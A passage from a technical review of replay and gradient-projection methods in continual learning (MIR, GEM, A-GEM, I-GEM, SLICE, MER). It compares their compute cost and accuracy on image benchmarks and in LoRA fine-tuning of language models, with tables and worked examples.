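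The running example also shows why a mixture might help, since replaying both old examples lowered all three losses, while replaying only the most harmed one stopped the new learning. But the measured gain from mixing is less than a percentage point over either rule. A mixture of nine parts MIR to one part inverse MIR did worse on CIFAR-100 than MIR alone, at 48.34%, which suggests that differences of this size could be noise.

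Two other rules pick examples without measuring interference. GRASP favours examples close to the average of their class, and SWIL favours old classes that resemble the new data. In *Watch Your Step*, Hickok and Kudithipudi (2024) compared them with ASER on a large pretrained object detector, which they trained on 15 new datasets in turn while replaying images from its original training. On a benchmark of familiar objects, the detector's mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, was 24.2 before the new training and 0.0 after it without replay. Replaying random images gave a score of 21.8, and replaying equal numbers from each class gave 22.2. GRASP and SWIL each scored 22.5, ASER scored 22.2, and a combination of GRASP and SWIL scored 22.1.

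Replaying any images therefore mattered far more than which images were chosen. Hickok and Kudithipudi, who did not test MIR, attribute the combination's poor result to a trade-off between selectivity and diversity. They also found that not replaying the same image twice within one dataset raised SWIL's score from 21.8 to 22.1 in a smaller set of runs.

The best balance seems to depend on the data. *Automatic Recall Machines* (2020) describes a method that generates old examples from the classifier itself, with an adjustable weight on diversity. A high weight worked best on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a low one on miniImageNet, where there are many more possibilities to choose from.

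*Beyond Class Marginals* (Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye, 2026) examines how long each class waits between replays. Its experiments mainly use ER-ACE, a version of random replay in which the loss on new examples leaves out earlier classes that are missing from the new batch. If a class is also missing from the replayed batch, the replayed examples push its output down and nothing pushes it up. On CIFAR-100, the downward drift in the output layer averaged 0.0019 when a class returned within four steps and 0.0093 when it took 33 or more.

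Their rule, randomised-pass replay, shuffles the stored classes, takes one example from each in turn, and reshuffles once every class has been used. With 100 classes and eight replayed examples per step, no class waits more than 25 steps. In a simulation, drawing eight random classes independently at each step produced waits of up to 117 steps. The rule needs no virtual update, and it beat independent draws by 0.72 to 1.67 points in the main experiments. The gain disappeared for a pretrained network with 32 replayed examples per step, where waits are short anyway.

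In the same setting, MIR's batches of 32 contained 7.4 different classes on average, against 21.7 for random replay, and its accuracy was much lower. Dai and colleagues note that the two methods also differ in their selection rule, so the comparison doesn't prove that having fewer classes per batch caused the lower accuracy.

Replaying a narrow selection of examples can even harm memories that the new data would not have affected. Bindra and Panwar prove this for linear networks, where learning splits into independent directions. New data that involve only some of these directions leave memories in the others intact. But if the replayed examples combine both kinds of direction in a correlated way, training on them also changes the directions that the new data don't involve. In one simulation, the error on memories in those directions was $5\times10^{-29}$ without replay and 0.03 with a correlated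 replay set. When the correlations in the replay set cancelled out, the error stayed at the level of rounding error. A rule that keeps picking similar examples is probably more likely to create such correlations than random choice, though Bindra and Panwar did not test MIR.

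## Accuracy and cost compared with random replay

GEM, A-GEM and MIR use computation to find which old examples an update would harm, while random replay uses its computation for training. This check is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy more than extra replay with the same computation would. On image benchmarks it seldom has, although there is less evidence about MIR than about GEM and A-GEM.

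### Work per step

Training on an image takes a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Suppose the forward pass takes one unit of compute and the backward pass takes two. A method then uses three units for each image it trains on and one for each image where it needs only the loss.

Random replay with ten new and ten stored images takes 60 units of computation. MIR with 50 candidates takes 30 units to compute the gradient for the virtual update, 100 to compute the candidates' losses before and after that update, and 60 for the real step on 20 images. The total is 190 units, about three times as much as random replay, and more than half of it is for scoring the candidates. Reusing the new batch's gradient in the real step can save 30 units, because the virtual and real steps start from the same parameters.

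Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, counted the arithmetic operations in working code. MIR needed 2.5 times as many operations, and GSS 6.5 times as many, as random replay.

The same units give the cost of the other methods for a batch of ten new images:

| Method | Images that need a gradient | Losses computed for scoring | Units per step |
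|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Random replay | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| A-GEM, reference batch of 10 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| MIR, 50 candidates | 30 | 100 | 190 |
| A-GEM, reference batch of 256 | 266 | 0 | 798 |
| GEM, 19 earlier tasks with 256 stored images each | 4,874 | 0 | 14,622 |

A-GEM needs only one extra gradient, but the compute required for that gradient depends on the size of the reference batch. The table leaves out GEM's quadratic program.

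GEM must also store one gradient per task while it solves that program. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues put the memory required at $P\times T$ numbers for $P$ parameters and $T$ tasks, compared with $2P$ for A-GEM. For the CIFAR network of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, with 1.1 million parameters and 20 tasks, GEM needs about 89 megabytes and A-GEM about 9, at four bytes per number. The 5,120 stored images take about 16 megabytes.

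### Measured times

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues timed the methods on a GPU, in seconds:

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 186 | 105 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 403 | 250 |
| A-GEM | 477 | 449 |
| GEM | 3,442 | 5,238 |

The timing table in "Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM" shows that A-GEM was 7 times faster than GEM on Permuted MNIST and 12 times faster on Split CIFAR, although the paper's text describes it as "about 100 times faster". Subtracting the time for plain training, which both methods need, raises the ratios only to about 11 and 15. The paper also claims that A-GEM needs about a tenth of GEM's memory, and this agrees with the formulas above.

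GEM takes a long time to run on Split CIFAR mainly because it needs a separate backward pass for each earlier task and has to solve a quadratic program. A GPU handles one large batch, as in A-GEM, much faster than many small ones. The number of images processed matters less, since A-GEM's large reference batch could cover the whole memory and the two methods therefore processed similar numbers late in training.

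A-GEM took about 7.8 times as long as plain training on Split CUB (420 seconds against 54) but about 1.3 times as long on Split AWA (5,221 seconds against 4,123).

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues later included random replay in their timings. On Split CIFAR, plain training took 87 seconds, random replay 116 and A-GEM 230. On Split CUB, they took 194, 255 and 510 seconds. A-GEM took about twice as long as random replay on both, although its reference batch was the same size as the replay batch and the two methods therefore required about the same arithmetic. A-GEM needs two separate gradients, whereas random replay can put the new and stored images through the network as a single batch of 20, so the ten extra images added only about a third to the time of plain training.

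Other groups' timings give the same order. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) timed many methods on the same GPU with 200 stored images of clothing. Random replay was the fastest. GEM was by far the slowest, and it slowed further as tasks accumulated. A-GEM was much faster than GEM, but *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (2023) says A-GEM still requires a great deal of computation and therefore tests it on only 50 tasks.

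### Accuracy with very small memories

The A-GEM paper did not compare A-GEM with random replay. All four of its authors then took part in the study that did, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues' paper on tiny memories. It used one pass over the data, 17 tasks on three of the benchmarks and 20 on Permuted MNIST, and gave the network the task label at test time. The table shows average accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest memories:

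| Benchmark | Stored per class | No protection | A-GEM | Replay, ring buffer | Replay, reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 1 | 53.5 | 62.1 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| Permuted MNIST | 15 | 53.5 | 66.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Split CIFAR | 1 | 40.6 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 53.1 |
| Split CIFAR | 13 | 40.6 | 63.1 | 64.3 | 68.5 |
| Split miniImageNet | 1 | 34.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Split miniImageNet | 13 | 34.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 61.3 |
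| Split CUB | 1 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 61.7 |
| Split CUB | 10 | 55.7 | 62.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |

Random replay with a ring buffer beat A-GEM in every comparison, but not always by a meaningful margin. With one image per class, it led by only about a point on Split CIFAR and miniImageNet, where results varied by two to three points between runs. With reservoir sampling and one image per class, replay did worse than A-GEM on three of the four benchmarks, because reservoir sampling tends to lose whole classes when the memory is small. Replay had a clear advantage on Permuted MNIST, and on Split CUB with larger memories.

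A-GEM also gained less from extra storage. Storing ten images per class instead of one raised its accuracy on Split CUB by 0.4 points, compared with 10.5 points for replay with a ring buffer, probably because A-GEM's stored images affect training only when the gradients conflict.

### Why ten stored images can be enough

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had expected that replay from a tiny memory would simply overfit it. To find out why it does not, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues trained a network on one Rotated MNIST task and then on a second with the digits at a different angle. They stored ten images from the first task, one per digit. Accuracy on the first task was 85% before training on the second began.

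Continued training on the ten stored images alone lowered accuracy on the first task's test images to 40%, so Lopez-Paz and Ranzato were right about that case. Training on the second task alone raised accuracy on the first task if the angles differed by less than 20 degrees and lowered it if the tasks were sufficiently different. Training on the stored images and the second task together gave better accuracy on the first task than training on the second task alone, at every angle tested.

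Their explanation is that the new data act as a regulariser, stopping the network from fitting accidental details of the stored images. Many parameter settings classify ten images correctly, but most of these settings fail on other images of the same digits. The new task supplies many more digits, which probably keep the network's detectors for strokes and shapes general enough to work on the old task too.

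The appendix compares replay with A-GEM in this experiment. Here "stored" is accuracy on the ten images in memory, and "test" is accuracy on unseen images from the first task:

| Angle between tasks | Images in task 2 | Replay, stored | Replay, test | A-GEM, stored | A-GEM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1,000 | 100% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 82.5% |
| 10° | 20,000 | 100% | 91.6% | 100% | 91.5% |
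| 90° | 1,000 | 100% | 69.4% | 73.3% | 52.1% |
| 90° | 20,000 | 100% | 33.4% | 100% | 33.0% |

After 1,000 new images, replay had memorised its ten stored images and A-GEM had not, but replay still did better on unseen images. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues conclude that A-GEM underfits because its updates are restricted. This holds only for short training, since the two methods were practically equal after 20,000 images. By then, with a 90-degree rotation, both had forgotten most of the first task.

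The regulariser can reduce accuracy. When the second task nearly contradicted the first, training on both tasks gave about 30% accuracy on the first task, compared with 40% from training on the memory alone. Ten stored images are therefore enough for related or short tasks, but this small experiment gives no reason to expect the same for long training on conflicting tasks.

### Averaging gradients instead of projecting them

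The running example with two parameters shows how a method that never checks for interference can protect old examples better. The new gradient is $(1,0)$, the old gradients are $(-1,2)$ and $(1,0)$, and a memory batch containing both old examples has the average gradient $(0,1)$. When the new and stored batches are the same size, random replay steps along the average of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which is $(0.5,\,0.5)$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first-order changes are:

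| Method | Update | New loss | Old loss 1 | Old loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | $(1,\,0)$ | $-0.1$ | $+0.1$ | $-0.1$ |
| GEM | $(0.8,\,0.4)$ | $-0.08$ | $0$ | $-0.08$ |
| Random replay | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | $-0.05$ | $-0.05$ | $-0.05$ |

Replay lowers both old losses, but it lowers the new loss only half as much as A-GEM does. For a new gradient $g$ and a memory gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$, replay changes the average memory loss by

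$$-\frac{\eta}{2}\left(g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}+\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\right)$$

The second term is the effect of training on the stored examples. It lowers the old loss even when the two gradients are perpendicular, as they are here. A-GEM has no such term. When the gradients conflict, A-GEM keeps the old loss constant, so it cannot reverse increases from earlier steps unless training on the new data also lowers that loss.

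The formula also implies that the old loss rises despite replay when the conflict $-g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}$ exceeds $\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$. This is most likely just after a task change, when the network has learned the stored examples well and their gradient is tiny, while the new examples have large gradients.

### GEM with a shared classifier

On Split CIFAR-10 with a shared classifier, GEM did no better than a network with no protection, and a larger memory did not help. In tests by Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues, GEM scored 16.8% with 20 stored images per class and 17.5% with 100, while random replay gained almost 14 points from the same increase. A network that recognises only the last two of the ten classes can reach at most 20%, so GEM had lost nearly everything except the last task.

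The shared classifier alone does not explain this, because GEM also used one on Split MNIST and beat random replay there. A likely explanation is the combination of a shared classifier and harder images. Every new batch contains only new classes, so training on it lowers the scores of the old ones. GEM's constraints prevent this only to the extent that it raises the loss on the stored images, and the network never trains fully on old and new classes together. It may need less of this joint training to distinguish simple digits than to distinguish photographs.

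In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven suggest that GEM does poorly because it minimises only the new task's loss and uses the memory just to constrain updates. They also cite two other comparisons in which random replay consistently outperformed both GEM and A-GEM.

### Tests with equal computation

The independent comparisons of MIR with random replay in the previous section range from a gain of about 1.5 points to a large loss. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) helps isolate such effects by splitting each method into rules for retrieving examples, updating the model and filling the memory. MIR changes only the retrieval rule and A-GEM only the update rule, and the survey fills the memory by reservoir sampling for both. A fair comparison also has to account for the resources each rule uses.

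Ghunaim and colleagues designed a test that penalizes slow methods. They used CLOC, a stream of 39 million photographs in chronological order, and the network has to predict which of 712 locations each photograph comes from. The network labels each new batch before training on it, and the score is its average accuracy on these batches. New batches keep arriving while a method trains, so slow methods skip some of them. If random replay can just keep up, MIR, which takes 2.5 times as much computation, trains on only two of every five batches.

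With 40,000 stored images, random replay reached 20.27% accuracy, MIR 11.89% and GSS 9.10%. The ranking was the same with 10,000 and 20,000 stored images. The competitors trained on fewer images, but this did not explain the gap. Ghunaim and colleagues also slowed random replay down until it trained on as few images as each competitor, with extra steps on those images, and it was still more accurate.

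They then slowed the stream so that MIR could train on every batch, and gave random replay extra steps to match MIR's computation. MIR finished 11 points behind. It also finished behind random replay with a single step per batch, so its extra computation cannot be the only problem. Replaying the old examples that conflict most with the new batch probably slows learning of the new data, as in the first-order example in the previous section. Learning the new data quickly matters most on CLOC.

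In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) question the emphasis on small memories. At the cloud prices they quote, storing a large continual learning dataset costs at most six cents a month, and one training run on it costs about $100. They therefore let every method store all past data and limited the number of training steps instead. In their main test, the network started with 1.2 million stored images from 1,000 classes and learned another 1,000 classes in 20 stages of 400 steps each.

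Prabhu and colleagues gave half as many training steps to rules that run the network over the stored images to choose among them, to offset the compute used by the extra forward passes. All of these rules did significantly worse than drawing images at random. Drawing equal numbers from each class, which takes almost no extra compute, sometimes helped, by 2.5 points in one setting. Prabhu and colleagues did not run MIR, GSS or ASER, which they judged unsuitable for their setting. Their result is evidence against MIR only by analogy, because the compute-heavy rules they tested selected images for being typical, uncertain or high-loss, not for interference.

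### Where a check may still pay

The best evidence for MIR comes from its own paper, in which MIR with one step per batch beat random replay with five steps on Split CIFAR-10. MIR also used less computation, 190 units per batch against 300 by the count above. Only the method's inventors have reported this comparison.

The two results are compatible because the test conditions differ. In Split CIFAR-10, new classes arrive suddenly, old classes never return, and the score counts all classes equally. CLOC changes gradually, and the score counts only the next batch. Ghunaim and colleagues also measured accuracy on held-out photographs from earlier in the stream. In the version of this test where MIR and GSS could both train on every batch, MIR beat random replay by 0.7 points and GSS beat it by 1.5. They acknowledge that photographs taken close together in time may resemble each other, which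 could have favoured replay, and that even the best scores were low.

When the equal-computation test was repeated on small datasets with 100 stored images, MIR was less accurate than random replay on CIFAR-10 (53.15% against 58.03%) and slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 (17.73% against 17.37%). These streams were randomly shuffled, so the data distribution did not change and there was little forgetting for MIR to prevent. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well MIR works in its intended use.

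Similarly, constraints may be preferable to replay when storage is the main limit, since Aljundi, Lin and colleagues got better accuracy from one constraint per stored digit than from replaying the same digits. The slow computation could be acceptable if privacy rules allow storing only a handful of examples and there is plenty of time for training.

### The temporary drop at task changes

Testing only at the end of each task misses much of the forgetting. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks drops sharply when a new task begins, then partly recovers, which they call the stability gap. On Split miniImageNet with a shared classifier, random replay finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but its lowest accuracy on each earlier task averaged only 0.5% across those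 tasks. The largest drop within any ten updates averaged 56.6 percentage points.

The drop is larger when tasks differ more. On Rotated MNIST with three tasks, increasing the angle between them from 10 to 80 degrees lowered random replay's final accuracy by 6.6 points. The average lowest accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to the sizes of the gradients. At the end of a task the network fits its stored examples well, so their gradient is close to zero, and the first updates on the new task follow the new task's gradient almost entirely. The replay gradient becomes large enough to restore performance on the old tasks only after these updates have reduced it. Penalties on changes to important parameters have the same weakness, because the penalty and its gradient are zero until the parameters have moved.

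For example, suppose the old loss is $\tfrac12(x-y)^2$ and the new loss is $5(x-1)^2$. The parameters start at $x=y=0$, where the old loss and its gradient are zero. Both losses are zero at $x=y=1$, and the old loss is zero along the straight line between the two points.

Gradient descent on the sum of the two losses, which replay approximates, does not follow that line. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step leads to $x=0.5$ and $y=0$, and the old loss rises to 0.125. It peaks at about 0.30 after four steps, because $x$ moves much faster than $y$, and then falls back towards zero. Even with extremely short steps, the old loss would peak at about 0.26.

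A better memory would not remove the drop in accuracy at task changes either. Hess and colleagues kept all the old training data and still saw accuracy on the first task fall severely at each change. Choosing more carefully which stored examples to replay, as MIR does, can only bring results closer to those with all the old data. At a task change, MIR's trial step would detect harm that the near-zero gradients don't reveal, but replaying the chosen examples would still have little effect at first, since their gradients are small.

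De Lange and colleagues found that GEM's accuracy dropped considerably more than random replay's on Split MNIST, although GEM should do better because its constraints depend on the direction of the old gradient and not on its size. At some task changes, GEM's correction shrank almost to nothing after the first updates, so the next few followed the new task's gradient almost exclusively. De Lange and colleagues leave the cause open. Curvature is one candidate, since the inner product is least accurate at predicting the effect of a fixed-length step when the old loss is near its minimum.

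### Replay combined with projection

In the invented problem, A-GEM takes the same first step as replay, because an old gradient of zero cannot conflict with anything. After that, the projection moves $x$ and $y$ by equal amounts. The old loss stays at 0.125 and never recovers. Hess and colleagues proposed to follow the replay gradient, which can repair old losses, and to project it whenever it conflicts with the old gradient:

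| Rule | Highest old loss | Final old loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.30 | 0 |
| A-GEM | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Replay with A-GEM's projection | 0.125 | 0 |

The combination has the lower peak and recovers fully. With a learning rate ten times smaller, its peak would also be 100 times lower, but replay's would not.

Real networks did not behave this way. Hess and colleagues registered their experiments in advance and used a shared classifier with 100 stored images per class. The table gives results for several passes over each task. "Lowest" is the average lowest accuracy on earlier tasks and "final" is the average accuracy at the end, both in percent:

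| Benchmark | Replay, lowest | Replay, final | With A-GEM, lowest | With A-GEM, final | With GEM, lowest | With GEM, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 83.1 | 91.9 | 82.5 | 91.8 | 84.1 | 93.7 |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 33.2 | 48.6 | 34.0 | 48.6 | 7.2 | 23.9 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 12.4 | 22.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Split miniImageNet | 8.6 | 16.9 | 8.3 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

In Domain CIFAR-100, every task uses the same 20 broad groups as labels but shows different members of each group. Adding A-GEM's projection made no significant difference on any benchmark. Adding GEM's projection helped modestly on Rotated MNIST but made accuracy collapse on the photograph benchmarks. On miniImageNet, final accuracy fell from 28.1% to 3.3% even with all the old data available, so a poor memory cannot be the whole explanation.

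The algebra suggests why A-GEM's projection did so little. During task $n$, Hess and colleagues gave the new loss a weight of $1/n$ and the old loss the rest. The combined gradient conflicts with the old one only if

$$g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}<-(n-1)\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

In the fifth task, a gradient is projected only if the conflict between the new and old gradients exceeds four times the squared length of the old one. That is rare once the old gradient has grown. In the single-pass test by Hess and colleagues on Domain CIFAR-100, A-GEM never projected a gradient, so combining it with replay was the same as using replay alone. GEM projected more often because it checks each earlier task separately. Hess and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two methods to one of GEM's settings, presumably the constant $\gamma$.

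Later work has looked for other ways to avoid the drop. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports sharp drops with partial or full recovery in four reinforcement learning algorithms. For two of them, performance on the first task stayed high along the straight line between the parameters before and after each later task. As in the invented problem, training could have avoided the drop by following this line.

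*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) changes the optimiser instead of the gradient. When all old data were available, this consistently made the drop in accuracy smaller, but the gains were smaller than earlier work had predicted. On Split CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first task, which consisted of vehicles, barely fell while the network learned animals, then dropped again when the last task introduced new vehicles. This fits the account of interference as a conflict between similar features with different labels.

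A simpler remedy is to introduce the new task gradually. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) raises the weight on the new task's loss step by step from zero, which substantially reduced the drop on Split CIFAR-10 compared with an abrupt switch. The method uses no inner products or trial steps, but it requires knowing when a new task begins.

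## Gradient agreement in language models

A gradient has one entry per trainable parameter, so it takes up as much space as the model. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, that is 14 GB. During the last of 20 tasks, GEM holds the new gradient and 19 old ones at the same time, which takes 280 GB. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, which must also hold the model and the optimiser's running averages. Saving the old gradients to disk does not help much, because they go out of date with every step and GEM has to recompute them.

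The stored examples need far less memory. With 256 texts of 1,000 tokens per task, at two bytes per token, the examples for all 20 tasks take about 10 MB. Computing the inner product is also feasible, since Yang and colleagues did it for models with up to 7 billion parameters. The obstacle is storing a separate gradient for every task, as GEM does. A-GEM needs only two gradients, or 28 GB. MIR needs a second copy of the parameters for its virtual update, which takes another 14 GB.

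### Constraints inside a small adapter

The usual way to fine-tune a large model cheaply is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and the rank $r$ is a small number such as 8. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, but its adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. At that ratio, GEM's 280 GB would shrink to about 1.1 GB. Training normally starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter has no effect at first.

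The adapter also changes which examples interfere. If $\Gamma$ is the loss gradient for the full matrix $W$, the chain rule gives $\Gamma A^{\top}$ as the gradient for $B$ and $B^{\top}\Gamma$ as the gradient for $A$. Suppose $W$ has one row and two columns, $r=1$, $A=(1,0)$ and $B=0$. A new example has the full gradient $(1,3)$ and an old one has $(1,-1)$, so their inner product is $-2$, which indicates interference. But the gradient for $A$ is zero because $B=0$, and the gradient for $B$ is 1 for both examples, so their inner product in the adapter is $+1$. A short step on the new example lowers both losses, because it changes only the first entry of $W$, where both full gradients are positive. The adapter's inner product is the right one to use here because training changes only $A$ and $B$.

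Tekmen, Yin and Tong apply this idea to GEM in *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA*. Their method, I-GEM (Iterative GEM), keeps GEM's constraints but computes them only on the adapter's parameters. It also replaces GEM's exact solver, which runs on the CPU, with a few approximate steps on the GPU. As before, let the rows of $G$ be the old gradients, $g$ the new gradient and $v$ the multipliers in GEM's dual problem. I-GEM repeats

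$$v\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;v-s\,(GG^{\top}v+Gg)\right)$$

a fixed number of times, between two and six, and then uses $g+G^{\top}v$ as the update. The step size $s$ has to be smaller than one divided by the largest eigenvalue of $GG^{\top}$, which I-GEM estimates as it goes.

In the running example, with $g=(1,0)$ and old gradients $(-1,2)$ and $(1,0)$, GEM's exact solution is $v=(0.2,\,0)$. Starting from $v=(0,\,0)$ with $s=0.1$, three rounds give $(0.1,\,0)$, $(0.15,\,0)$ and $(0.175,\,0)$. The update is then $(0.825,\,0.35)$ instead of $(0.8,\,0.4)$. Its inner product with the first old gradient is $-0.125$, so it still does an eighth as much harm as the plain step. I-GEM begins the next batch from the last $v$ instead of from zero. If the gradients have barely changed, three more rounds bring the first multiplier to 0.197.

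Tekmen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and adapters of rank 8. The model sorted news items from the AG News collection into four classes, and the three tasks differed only in how common each class was. All three methods worked inside the adapter:

| Method | Average accuracy, five runs | Backward transfer | Time per projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 77.45% ± 3.26 | −0.104 | 1.96 s |
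| A-GEM | 76.01% ± 1.79 | −0.103 | 0.0002 s |
| I-GEM | 77.41% ± 3.25 | −0.110 | 0.002 s |

I-GEM projected gradients about 900 times faster than GEM at practically the same accuracy. It was 1.4 points more accurate than A-GEM, which Tekmen and colleagues call decisive, but that gap is smaller than the variation between runs, and A-GEM forgot slightly less. The timings cover only the projection, not the backward passes on the stored examples. With three tasks, GEM's dual problem has at most two unknowns, so most of its two seconds of projection time was probably overhead, such as moving data to the CPU.

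The experiment is also too small to show that the adapter solves the storage problem. Three full gradients of this model take about 4 GB even at 32 bits per number, which would have fit easily on the H100 that Tekmen and colleagues used. They did not compare I-GEM with random replay or with unprotected training. They also passed the projected gradient to AdamW, which can undo part of the projection.

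### GEM and random replay at seven billion parameters

Ma and colleagues did make the comparison with replay, again on Mistral. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that also compresses the frozen weights to four bits. One adapter learned to classify news, then to judge the sentiment of film reviews, then to extract information in a structured format, with 32 updates per task. The GEM variant had one constraint per earlier task, and replay added about one old example for every ten new ones. The figures are percentages, averaged over two runs:

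| Method | News, just learned | News, final | Sentiment, just learned | Sentiment, final | Average of all three tasks, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.0 | 55.5 | 95.3 | 78.1 | 77.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.0 | 53.9 | 93.8 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| GEM in the adapter | 82.0 | 68.8 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 82.0 |
| Random replay | 82.0 | 81.3 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 90.9 |

GEM prevented half of the forgetting on news but none on sentiment, while replay prevented nearly all of it on both. Replay's lead of almost nine points in average accuracy comes from only two runs, but it agrees with the results on photographs.

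In the task with invented codes described earlier, constraints came closer to replay. The old questions are the same as before, and the figures are averages over eight runs:

| Method | 23 old questions | Two further sets | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.43% | 3.65% | 92.40% |
| One average constraint, before Adam | 97.83% | 54.58% | 92.00% |
| One constraint per kind of question, before Adam | 96.74% | 77.40% | 89.01% |
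| Random replay | 97.83% | 73.96% | 93.80% |

With separate constraints, the model retained slightly more of the two further sets than with replay, but it learned the new task less well. In related runs, an adapted version of I-GEM kept 96.20% of the 23 answers and replay kept 98.37%. Replay needed few old examples, as adding 42 to 2,048 new ones kept 84.24% of the answers and adding 108 kept 97.28%.

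Replay can also damage old answers that it does not rehearse. When the new task was structured extraction, the model answered 97.92% of the two further sets exactly after plain training, but only 75.21% after training with replay. Some of these failures were only in form, as the replay-trained model still had the right content in 99.58% of its answers on one of the sets.

Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025), in *When Less is More*, also found that a small memory helps considerably. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on language understanding and then on mathematics. After the mathematics training, storing 0.1% of the earlier data raised accuracy on language understanding from 45% to 65%. Each result comes from a single run.

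Neither Tekmen and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues ran GEM in its original form, which constrains all the parameters and uses plain gradient descent. Neither study includes MIR, nor do the studies of pre-training and safety discussed below. Testing MIR with LoRA would take little extra storage, because the virtual update changes only a copy of the adapter, which is small. The main added computation would be calculating the loss of every candidate text twice at each step.

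### Choosing where the adapter starts

Projecting the gradient once, before training begins, takes much less computation than projecting it at every step. The matrix $A$ determines which directions $B$ can use in its first updates, so a good starting point might help the adapter avoid conflict. *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning* (Pasquali, Barros and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind called SLICE. It averages the gradient over some tens of batches of the new task, and likewise over a sample of old data. If the inner product of the two averages is negative, SLICE projects the new gradient with the formula that A-GEM and PCGrad use, or removes only a chosen fraction of the conflict. It then uses a singular value decomposition of the result to set the starting values of $A$ and $B$, and discards the old data.

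The projection's guarantee no longer holds after this last step. SLICE builds $B$ from the strongest $r$ output directions of the projected gradient but $A$ from the next $r$ input directions rather than the matching ones, so the initial product $BA$ is exactly perpendicular to the projected gradient. Pasquali and colleagues took this recipe from an earlier method, LoRA-GA, because it had worked well, and they acknowledge that nobody has fully explained why.

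LoRA-GA does the same without looking at old data, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the projection. Pasquali and colleagues used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They also searched all 1.37 million ways of picking five tasks out of 46 for sequences whose gradients oppose each other most. The table shows the average score over all tasks after the last one, on a scale from 0 to 100, with full projection for SLICE:

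| Task sequence | Forgetting, ordinary LoRA | Final score, ordinary LoRA | Final score, LoRA-GA | Final score, SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 1 | −0.8 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Standard 2 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| TRACE benchmark | −0.1 | 10.3 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Opposing gradients 1 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 17.6 | 29.5 |
| Opposing gradients 2 | 1.4 | 25.1 | 16.5 | 14.2 |
| Opposing gradients 3 | 22.0 | 4.3 | 14.5 | 16.6 |

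Pasquali and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but the projection clearly helped on only one sequence. On the second opposing sequence, ordinary LoRA beat both alternatives by a wide margin. The first column also shows that opposing gradients did not reliably predict forgetting. Two of the three opposing sequences caused heavy forgetting, but the other caused less than one of the standard sequences did.

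### Training the gradients to agree

Constraints correct a conflict after it has appeared. MER (Meta-Experience Replay), the method of Riemer and colleagues, instead tries to move the network to parameters where conflicts are rarer. For two random examples $i$ and $j$, the ideal objective is

$$L_i+L_j-\alpha\,g_i\cdot g_j,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much agreement counts relative to the losses. Minimising this directly requires the gradient of the inner product, $H_i g_j+H_j g_i$, and so second derivatives of the loss.

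MER avoids them by using Reptile, a procedure from research on learning to learn. Reptile takes $k$ ordinary steps on successive batches, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_k$, and then keeps only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the movement:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta_0+\epsilon\,(\theta_k-\theta_0)$$

Two steps are enough to see where the inner product comes from. The first moves the parameters by $-\beta g_1$, where $\beta$ is the learning rate. At the new position, the gradient of the second batch is no longer $g_2$ but approximately $g_2-\beta H_2 g_1$. The total movement is therefore $-\beta\,(g_1+g_2-\beta H_2 g_1)$. If the two batches are equally likely to come in either order, the last term averages to half of $H_2g_1+H_1g_2$, which is the gradient of $g_1\cdot g_2$. The average movement is

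$$-\beta\,\nabla\!\left(L_1+L_2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,g_1\cdot g_2\right).$$

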